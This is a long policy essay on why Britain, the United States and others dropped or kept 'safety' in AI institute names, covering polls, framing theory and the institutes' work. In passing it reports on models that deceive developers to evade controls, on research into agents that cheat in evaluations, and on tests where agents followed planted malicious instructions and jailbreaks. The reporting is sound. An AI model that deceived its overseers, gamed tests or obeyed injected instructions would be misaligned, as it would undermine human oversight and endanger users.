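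The wording changed most at the Paris summit. In Seoul, ministers had written fairly precisely about models that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. Nine months later, the Paris signatories praised the earlier summits' work on AI safety but devoted most of their statement to access, markets, jobs and the environment. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. British officials complained that the statement didn't deal enough with national security, and in his speech at the summit, Vice President Vance attacked the emphasis on safety.

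The Indian government went further in the same direction, and the change of title accurately reflected the change of subject. It wanted the benefits of AI to reach poorer countries, so its declaration is about sharing computing power, training workers and using AI for development. The declaration has a theme on "secure and trusted AI", but in less detail than at Seoul. This was a reasonable agenda for a host whose citizens mostly have no say over frontier models and may never benefit from them.

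The word "safety" remained in the summits' background reading. The scientific review that Britain commissioned at Bletchley came out again shortly before the Delhi meeting, still under the title *International AI Safety Report*.

### The Paris Call

The word "safety" returned to a title on 9 November 2026, when Macron, who had hosted the Action Summit, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. The meeting produced the "Paris Call for AI safety and security", whose supporters want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Dutch government published the text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published a version titled *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

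The commitments are closer to those made at Seoul than to those made at the Action Summit. Independent evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and developers should warn others of serious incidents and be able to shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed, and reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. CeSIA has a point, since the Élysée announced no timetable or penalties. Still, the text includes loss of control after two summit declarations left it out, which is good evidence against a steady drift away from the subject.

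Japan, which has an AI Safety Institute, took part but did not sign the text on AI safety, because its government didn't want to commit to a particular approach yet, the Egyptian site Elbalad News (2026) reported. In UA.News' *Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi calls for AI cooperation*, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi nonetheless lists cyberattacks and loss of control together as security challenges. American officials in 2025 used "security" mainly for hostile people and states, but Takaichi also uses it for a system that nobody can control. Later that month, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported plans for a tougher law whose key phrase is "advanced AI".

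### American state laws

The two American states with the best-known laws on frontier models use the older vocabulary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act dates from September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislators later amended it to follow California's law more closely.

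The important terms in California are "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

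California's law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term includes the theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, which most engineers would call a security incident. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents deceived their developer in this way.

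### Terms in use by late 2026

The dates show when each government or body adopted the term or, where marked "in use", when it was still using it.

| Government or body | Term | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States, executive branch | Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 |
| California | Frontier artificial intelligence, catastrophic risk | September 2025 |
| New York | AI safety, in the RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
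| Britain | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| European Union | Systemic risk, in the AI Act | 2024 |
| European Union | Safety and Security, in the code of practice | July 2025 |
| France | *Sécurité*, in the national institute's name | January 2025 |
| France and other supporters of the Paris Call | AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 |
| China | *Anquan*, for both safety and security | In use, 2026 |
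| China | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | 26 September 2026 |
| Russia | Artificial intelligence, with an objection to the American term | 12 October 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | In use, October 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, and no plan to adopt "SI" | In use, October 2026 |
| Singapore and Canada | AI Safety Institute | In use, mid-2026 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | In use, May 2026 |
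| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 |
| International network of institutes | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

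## Why the words changed

Britain and the United States took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes, while Japan, Canada and Australia kept it, even though all five deal with the same AI models, mostly from the same few companies. Politicians, journalists and researchers have suggested reasons that fall into five groups. The table gives each one with a prediction that could count for or against it and, in the right-hand column, the nearest thing an official said. The explanations are mostly inferences by people other than the officials.

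| Explanation | What it predicts | Nearest official statement |
|---|---|---|
| Party politics | A new party in power drops the word, along with work on bias and disinformation | Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation |
| Growth and competition | The renamed body helps industry, and allies move closer to Washington | Kyle's hope to "unleash AI and grow the economy" |
| Changed risks | The new name follows a jump in what models can do, and other countries facing the same models change too | Kyle's "clear upward trend" in capabilities that matter for national security |
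| Institutional survival | Staff and tasks stay much the same under a name that ministers like | Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" |
| Public opinion | Officials pick a word to suit what voters want or to calm what they fear | Kyle's "public expectations", and the White House's wish to show AI's "promise" |

### Party politics

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had given the first summit its title. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, promised to keep AI free from ideological bias and censorship, and said AI would create jobs for American workers.

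One of his two reasons for distrusting safety rules was that large companies ask for them. He argued that when a dominant company wants safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would help the public or the company. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* described this as an argument about monopoly presented as one about fairness.

Vance's other reason was censorship. He complained about the European Union's rules on taking down online content, and said that stopping adults from reading what a government considers misinformation was quite different from stopping a predator from reaching a child. He also mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women.

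Vance mentioned "safety" and censorship close together, though he never said outright that one meant the other. The link was easy to make because governments had included bias and disinformation in AI safety in 2023. Sympathetic listeners made the same connection. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation.

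He spoke much more favorably of security, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to stop hostile states from getting dangerous capabilities. An official who agreed with the whole speech could therefore drop the word "safety" and keep testing models for national-security risks, which is roughly what Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June.

The American dates mostly fit this explanation. The renaming followed a change of party in the White House, and NIST had reportedly removed "AI fairness" from its research agreement by March. Republican dislike of the name also predated Vance's speech, since Obernolte had proposed a name without "safety" in late 2024. But officials were reportedly still planning a "Center for AI Safety and Leadership" at the end of May, fifteen weeks after the Paris speech, so the word can't have been completely unacceptable. Lutnick's complaint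 also fits the explanation poorly, because he said people had used *national security* as an excuse for censorship and then made national security the center's main business.

Party politics explains little about Britain's change of name. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak founded the institute, and Labour kept its name for seven months after winning the election of July 2024. Labour also faced no campaign against the word "safety". Kyle's announcement closely matched Vance's remarks about children and opinions three days earlier. Kyle announced a team on child abuse images and ruled out work on freedom of speech. But ministers had announced their law on child abuse images before Vance's speech, and a new team with the Home Office takes more than three days to arrange. If Vance influenced the announcement, it was probably in the line about bias and free speech, which someone could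 have added late.

### Growth, and staying close to Washington

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's main declaration on the day Vance spoke. Sixty countries signed, including France, China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, and wanted the technology to be safe, secure and trustworthy.

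The British government said it agreed with much of this but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. Britain signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the same summit, so the environment doesn't seem to have been the problem.

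Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. A spokesperson said "This isn't about the US" and that Britain had acted in its own national interest. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* included both the denial and reports that Washington disliked the declaration's wording on "sustainable and inclusive" AI.

UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". After the renaming that Friday, Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Britain had a motive to stay on good terms with Trump, who was about to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. The BBC understood that ministers would not retaliate immediately because they wanted good relations with his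 administration.

A motive and suggestive timing are weak evidence, and the British government's account is at least consistent. It complained on Tuesday that a declaration neglected national security, and on Friday it put "security" in its institute's name. It also wasn't copying an American name, because the US government kept the name AI Safety Institute for almost four more months and then chose a new one that didn't include "security".

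The wish for growth is easier to document because ministers often talked about it. The day before the renaming, Axios reported that Kyle had called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". In its announcement, the UK government argued that a revitalised institute would help the economy by raising public confidence in AI, which would lead more businesses to use it. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in the British trade publication Computing, noted that ministers were celebrating growth of 0.1 per cent and interpreted the renaming and the refusal in Paris as signs that Labour wanted growth from lightly regulated innovation.

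But the argument about confidence is a reason to have a testing institute, whatever its name. A government thinking only about growth could also have chosen a better name. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, suggested "AI Solutions Institute", for a body that would spread good ways of using AI. Bhatti wanted a growth policy and evidently didn't think the renaming was one, complaining that ministers were instead "doubling down" on narrow risks.

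The pursuit of growth better explains the American institute's change of name. Lutnick added "Innovation" to the name, made the center industry's main contact in government and told it to resist foreign regulation. Business had wanted this kind of change. In March 2025, Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called Vance's move beyond safety debates a "much-needed paradigm shift". Carvão (2025) later described the American renaming as a turn towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

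Party politics and competition are hard to separate as motives in the American case because Vance appealed to both in one speech. Lutnick's decision to drop the old institute's work on discrimination is easier to explain as politics, since companies had worked with the institute voluntarily and gained very little from the change. The instruction to fight foreign rules fits better with competition.

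### Better models and greater risks

Kyle (2025) offered evidence about risk in his letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities "most relevant to national security" had been rising clearly for 18 months. He gave no figures, but he may well have been right, because he had an institute that tested these capabilities.

The trend Kyle described doesn't explain why the name changed in February 2025. It went back eighteen months before the letter, to August 2023, so it had been running for the whole time the institute was called the AI Safety Institute. The large gains in cyberattack capability that the AI Security Institute measured came in 2026, at least ten months after Kyle renamed it and at least six after Lutnick renamed the American body.

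Kyle's decision to put more people on cyberattacks and crime is defensible, since good officials act on a trend before it becomes alarming, and the events of 2026 make the decision look wise. But the growing threat doesn't explain the change of name, because the founding plan of 2023 already put cyberattacks and weapons among the first things to test, under the word "safety". A growing danger from hackers is a reason to add work on hacking, but not to exclude work on bias, unless the institute was short of staff, and Kyle didn't say it was.

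The comparison with other countries is even stronger evidence against the idea that some governments dropped "safety" because models had become more dangerous. If that were the reason, Japan, South Korea and Canada should have dropped the word too.

The risk explanation fits Washington's later actions better. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that had "Security" in its title and based its threshold for frontier models entirely on their cyber capabilities. Gains in those capabilities were much easier to see by then than in 2025, when Lutnick based his argument mainly on innovation and censorship, not on new test results.

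### The same work under an acceptable name

An agency that depends on politicians may be able to continue its work by dropping a word they dislike. If this happened, we would expect the agency's tasks to have changed less than its name, and the tasks that disappeared to have been the politically risky ones.

The American institute had good reason to try, since it had barely survived the staff cuts of early 2025. It kept testing models, but its remit no longer included discrimination. Officials apparently found the institute's name easier to change than its work. The abandoned plan for a "Center for AI Safety and Leadership" kept most of the institute's tasks, and Lutnick kept the model testing when he announced a different name days later.

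Nobody has shown who wanted that outcome, though. Lutnick may have had his own reasons for keeping the testing, in which case the staff didn't save it by accepting a new name. If officials did plan a quiet rescue, they are unlikely to have said so. That makes the explanation hard to disprove, which is a reason to be careful with it. It also doesn't account for the center's new instructions on foreign regulation, which went well beyond what the center needed to survive.

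The British institute faced no comparable threat, since the government was funding it and had announced no plan to close it. Kyle and the institute's chair, Hogarth, stressed continuity, and they had a point, because crime and security were already in the remit. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that the remit had been much wider than that. At most, ministers protected the part of the work they already liked. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

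### Public opinion

Kyle told Onwurah that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he didn't cite a survey. Birtwistle expected the opposite effect, warning that ignoring bias could turn people against the technology and pointing to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

American public opinion gave Lutnick no reason to drop "safety" either. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77 per cent of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 per cent preferred fast progress with some mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Even among millennials, the generation most in favour of speed, 63 per cent preferred slower progress.

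By 2026, AI had an image problem that a new name, such as "Super Intelligence", might seem to solve. In a March telephone survey of 1,397 American adults by Quinnipiac University, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In the same survey, 65 per cent opposed AI data centers in their own community and 70 per cent expected fewer jobs (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*).

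Quinnipiac asked again just before Trump signed his order, and it published the results the day after in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, from the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, gives the sample size and dates. In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran their own poll, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

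| Poll | Sample | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, margin of error 3.5 points | Whether they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac, same survey | The same | Which concerned them more, AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" | 52% use by humans, 33% autonomous agents, 2% volunteered "no harm", 12% no opinion |
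| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults, number not given in the newspaper's report | Whether AI was developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |

The headline figure of 73 per cent combines people who were very concerned about human survival with those who were somewhat concerned. Because the wording was "could potentially", someone who thinks the danger is real but remote can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The 38 per cent who were very concerned are therefore probably a better guide to how many people are seriously worried.

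Respondents had to choose between misuse and autonomous agents, so the 33 per cent who chose agents are not the only ones who fear AI acting alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that models would harm people on their own, and even more worried about people misusing them. These American answers from 2026 can't explain why a British minister chose "security" nineteen months earlier, although the word would suit a public that fears human misuse most.

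About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Around three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Sixty-seven per cent of people disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

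He therefore had a political reason to want AI to sound better, as the midterm elections were five weeks away when he signed the order. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published the same day, found that 71 per cent of Americans preferred to vote for candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The share expecting more harm than good was 53 per cent in September, hardly different from March, so opinion had already been bad for at least six months. Trump first complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025. White House officials said that "artificial" sounded fake and that "super" showed the technology's promise. Those reasons are close to a wish to make AI popular, but no official has said that this was the new name's purpose.

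The choice of word is the bigger problem. As the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé pointed out, people who worry about human survival and want machines kept under control are unlikely to find "Super Intelligence" reassuring. A government that had studied these polls would probably have chosen a duller name or promised stricter testing, since 86 per cent of respondents in the September survey supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. None of the poll questions above mentioned the new name, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

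A simpler explanation is that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and likes the word "super". His long campaign against the old term suggests that personal taste explains the choice better than polling does. Public opinion may have made his advisers more willing to accept the change.

### Different reasons in London and Washington

Britain's wish to stay close to Washington best explains when it renamed its institute, although this is an inference and Downing Street denied it. The choice of the word "security" is better explained by a real interest in the subject. Kyle's officials could settle much of the question by publishing their drafts. If they had chosen "AI Security Institute" before Trump won the November 2024 election, the case for American influence would be much weaker.

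Britain's later behaviour also suggests that influence is limited. The government has shown no sign of adopting "Super Intelligence", although doing so would please Trump far more than renaming one institute did. Ministers may have been willing to make a small change that suited their own policy, but not one that would have made them look silly at home.

The American renaming of 2025 needs more than one explanation. Party politics best explains the subjects Lutnick removed, while competition best explains the tasks he added. The continued testing is consistent with officials trying to save the institute, but also with Lutnick simply finding it useful. Trump's own preference and his wish to promote the industry are the main explanations for the 2026 order.

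The need to survive may explain the international network's change of name better than it explains either national institute's. The American center could accept the name the network adopted in December 2025, and it didn't require the Japanese or the Canadians to rename anything. The network didn't give this as its reason, but its members kept working together.

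## Whether the words change which risks get attention

Kyle and Lutnick gave their institutes new tasks along with new names, so a list of tasks can't show whether the words had any effect. Words could still matter by changing what people notice about AI, or what they are willing to let a government do about it. Framing theory describes the first possibility, and securitisation theory describes the second.

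### How framing works

Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave the best-known definition of framing in 1993. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so that people come to see the problem, its cause, its moral significance or its remedy in a particular way.

If a minister describes an institute's work as "security", people think of what they already associate with the word, such as burglars, spies and locks. They look for an attacker to blame and favour remedies that keep attackers out. The minister doesn't have to say anything false for this to happen. Entman stressed that frames also work by omission, since people are unlikely to demand a remedy for a problem nobody has mentioned.

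The table applies his four functions to a risk that fits the word "security" well and one that fits it badly.

| Function of a frame | Cyberattack | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers | A hiring model marks women down |
| Identify the cause | A criminal or a hostile state | Past hiring decisions, and an employer who didn't check |
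| Pass judgement | The attacker is to blame | Blame is spread among the employer, the developer and earlier managers |
| Suggest a remedy | Test models for hacking skills, repair networks, prosecute | Audit decisions, change the data, let applicants appeal |

Only the first case involves an attacker, so the word "security" gives readers no particular reason to think of the hiring model, even though it may do just as much damage over ten years.

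But people don't always accept a frame. A civil-rights lawyer who hears "AI security" may still think first of biased policing software. Entman's theory predicts a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure its strength.

### How securitisation works

In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation, which describes how an ordinary political issue becomes a security issue. In their account, someone with authority says that something people value faces a threat to its existence. The speaker argues that normal procedures are too slow or too weak, and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The issue becomes securitised only if the relevant audience accepts the argument. Until then, the speaker has made what the three scholars call a securitising move.

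The risk of cyberattacks by AI has received some policy attention. In his June 2026 order on AI and security, Trump presented advanced models as a danger to government networks and called for secret tests, but participation was voluntary for developers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions a better example of an exceptional measure, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It seems very unlikely that the same government would make a company withdraw a model because it was biased against women.

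In 2023, Vice President Harris used the language of survival for discrimination too, saying that a faulty or biased algorithm could be "existential" for the person it harmed. But she didn't ask for emergency powers, and governments continued to treat bias as a matter for ordinary policy.

One reason may be how security officials count harm. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, the pioneer of risk analysis, who distinguished two ways of valuing risk. On an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, because the harm to one person gets worse the longer it lasts. On a societal scale, the two cases are equally bad because only the total counts. Starr thought military organisations leaned towards the societal scale, while democratic governments mixed the two. A biased algorithm that wrongly sends a few people to prison looks much more serious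 on the individual scale.

An issue left out of security policy can still be handled well. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, where people can argue openly and courts can check what officials do. Democracies handle discrimination in roughly this way. Kyle could therefore have been right to leave biased AI to other officials, if they had the staff and the access to models to deal with it.

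### Experiments on the name itself

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments in which only the name of a system changed. In one, 397 adults, mostly British, each rated one of ten terms from 1 to 5 on several qualities, with no other information about the system. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". Participants also rated it more human-like than "computer" (2.39 against 1.65) and harder to control (3.52 against 4.22, where higher means more controllable).

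When the same people compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the term used for it made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the comparison made people think of the system simply as "not a human", whatever it was called.

In the other experiment, 622 adults read a few sentences about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system judged his performance from recordings of his customer calls. In the second, the system told him which machine part to check. The researchers changed the name of the system, or replaced it with a human manager, and asked participants how much they trusted the decision and how fair it was to Chris. The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

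| Who or what decides | Trust, judging performance | Trust, assigning work | Fairness, judging performance | Fairness, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
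| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

People trusted the system's judgement of Chris 1.19 points more when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence". That is a large effect for a change of name, but the system's job mattered about twice as much. People trusted "artificial intelligence" 2.46 points more when it assigned work than when it judged Chris. The "sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted system for judging Chris but the least trusted for assigning work, so a name that raises trust in one setting may lower it in another.

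These results need some caution because each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, and the trust and fairness scores each rest on a single question. The name had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT, when fewer people had used a system they thought of as AI.

Langer and colleagues found that the name people associated with great ability did not inspire much trust, which is awkward for the White House. "Super Intelligence" might make software sound even more capable without making people any happier to be judged by it, though this is a guess because the study didn't test that term.

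A larger and more recent experiment found much less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 815 responses. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, for example saying that nobody understands how models "think", while others said the same thing in mechanical terms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

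The human-like wording did not substantially change any of these views. A further group of 97 people read articles that warned openly about catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, so the questions could detect a change.

The two studies' results may differ because Langer's participants had almost nothing to go on except the name, while Hou's had several pages of explanation. A label probably matters most to people who know little else about the thing it describes, such as a voter who sees "AI Security Institute" in a headline, and much less to a minister who has read the institute's reports. Hou and colleagues also tested only the immediate effect of one reading session. They point out that small effects could build up when people see the same language every day for years.

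Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares "AI safety" with "AI security", or "superintelligence" with "artificial intelligence". A simple experiment could ask two groups to read the same description of a testing institute, with only its name changed, and then divide £100 million among work on hacking, loss of control and discrimination. Because the sum is fixed, people would have to spend less on one risk to spend more on another, as officials do.

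### Experiments on stories about risk

Most of the other studies change the message as well as the words. The largest, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. It consisted of three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the others saw five, with short introductions, about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

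Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February study and 0.25 in June. Their views on immediate harms changed less consistently. In February they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms (by 0.18 points), whereas distraction would have lowered the rating. In May they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger June study. In June, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

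This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals forget about bias, but weaker evidence about governments. A person can give every risk a high score, but an institute that hires ten bioweapons experts may have no money left for an expert on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

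Campaigners' message tests also give some reason to doubt that the largest danger always gets the most attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that people become more concerned about AI when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and argue that stories of extinction have not mobilised people for long. Several of them work for groups that want the public to be more active on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works but also a position to promote.

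An American experiment from 2015 comes closer to testing national-security language. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 61 per cent of people supported autonomous weapons described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Support was 41 per cent when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, some of the 20-point gap may reflect a preference for weapons that work better, whatever language is used to describe them.

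Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans and found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The name "Super Intelligence" could have a similar effect on support for regulation because it promises progress, but the experiment tested messages that made claims about the world, which a name alone does not do.

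Public support for "safety" over innovation seems fairly stable. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in several countries chose between different designs for AI rules. On average, they preferred safety to innovation whichever use of AI the rules covered, and they favored international rules more strongly when the rules covered military AI.

The word "security" may be less popular than its users assume. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation to 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models. But the questions differed in policy as well as wording. The testing question, according to the AI Policy Institute, described work the government was already doing with companies, so a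 voter who wanted something stricter might have said no. Republicans were somewhat more supportive than Democrats of the proposals framed around security.

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) studied politicians' attention by working with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on links or signed up for an online seminar. Compared with the control group, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent. Legislators responded equally to messages about ethics and messages about the economy.

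That result is evidence against the idea that politicians ignore ethical questions about AI, but it doesn't show what they do when ethical concerns compete with concerns about a foreign threat. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes geopolitics, economics and ethics as three prominent ways of presenting AI policy in the United States, but the comparison in the emails covered only economics and ethics.

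### What the institutes did before and after

If the new names changed priorities, the institutes' work should show it. The table sorts their main published work and announced projects by type of risk.

| Type of risk | Britain, before February 2025 | Britain, after | United States, before June 2025 | United States, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and of safeguards | The same subjects, with a new team on crime | Joint tests with Britain, draft guidance on misuse | Voluntary tests, some in classified settings, and evaluations of Chinese models |
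| Loss of control | Tests of AI agents, basic safety research | Tests of autonomy, research on control, the Alignment Project | Tests of how well models do AI research | Research on agents that cheat in evaluations |
| Social harm | Research on society's resilience, an early test for bias | Research on influence over people and on voice AI, with bias excluded | Guidance on marking AI-generated content | Tests for Chinese government narratives, and a planned group on bias in NIST's consortium |

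In Britain, testing for misuse continued. In its early work, the AI Security Institute had tested leading models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, ability to act as agents, and strength of safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes trends in tests that began in November 2023. Those trends span the institute's renaming in February 2025, so it is very unlikely to have replaced its tests then.

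Loss of control gained attention, although ministers had left it out of the press release on the renaming. The institute published its research agenda in May 2025. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported that the institute's priorities included keeping AI under human control, and that it was putting more emphasis on technical solutions, including alignment. The December trends report covered early signs of autonomy. According to the journalist Greenberg, these appeared only in controlled experiments, and no model in the tests behaved harmfully of its own accord.

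Despite its name, the AI Security Institute funds work that most engineers would call safety, not only defences against criminals and spies. The best example is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. On 19 February 2026, the institute announced the project's first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. Not all of that money comes from the institute, but it is a large sum compared with the institute's own stated funding of £66 million a year.

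The British institute's name and its work are hardest to match on social harm. Kyle excluded bias, and the institute seems to have stopped working on it, though that work may never have been large. A February 2024 progress report described an early test for bias in language models, but the institute's summary of its main work at the time didn't mention bias.

The AI Security Institute also continued other research on society. The May 2025 agenda included AI's influence on people's opinions, which is close to the work on manipulation that ministers had stopped mentioning. In February 2026 the institute began a project with ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, on the security and the social effects of voice AI. In June, under the heading "Human Influence", it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. An official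 could describe this as research on fraud or on honesty without changing the work itself.

The American institute's record under its old name was shorter. In November 2024 it published the results of testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, jointly with Britain. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards. It didn't cover discrimination, despite the broad remit Harris had promised. In testing, at least, the institute already had the priorities later associated with "security" before it dropped "safety" from its name.

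CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models were a real change. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI later evaluated other Chinese models.

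CAISI had a political reason to find such faults, since Lutnick had told it to look for them in foreign systems. Even so, the gap on jailbreaks is too large to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who builds an agent on a DeepSeek model. But an American hospital can learn little about whether the American model it uses is good enough from an evaluation designed to compare rival countries.

CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese government, and reported that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. This is a test for slanted answers, which many people in 2023 would have classed as bias or disinformation. The change fits Entman's theory well, because once a foreign adversary was seen as the cause, slant became a proper subject for a body whose remit no longer included discrimination.

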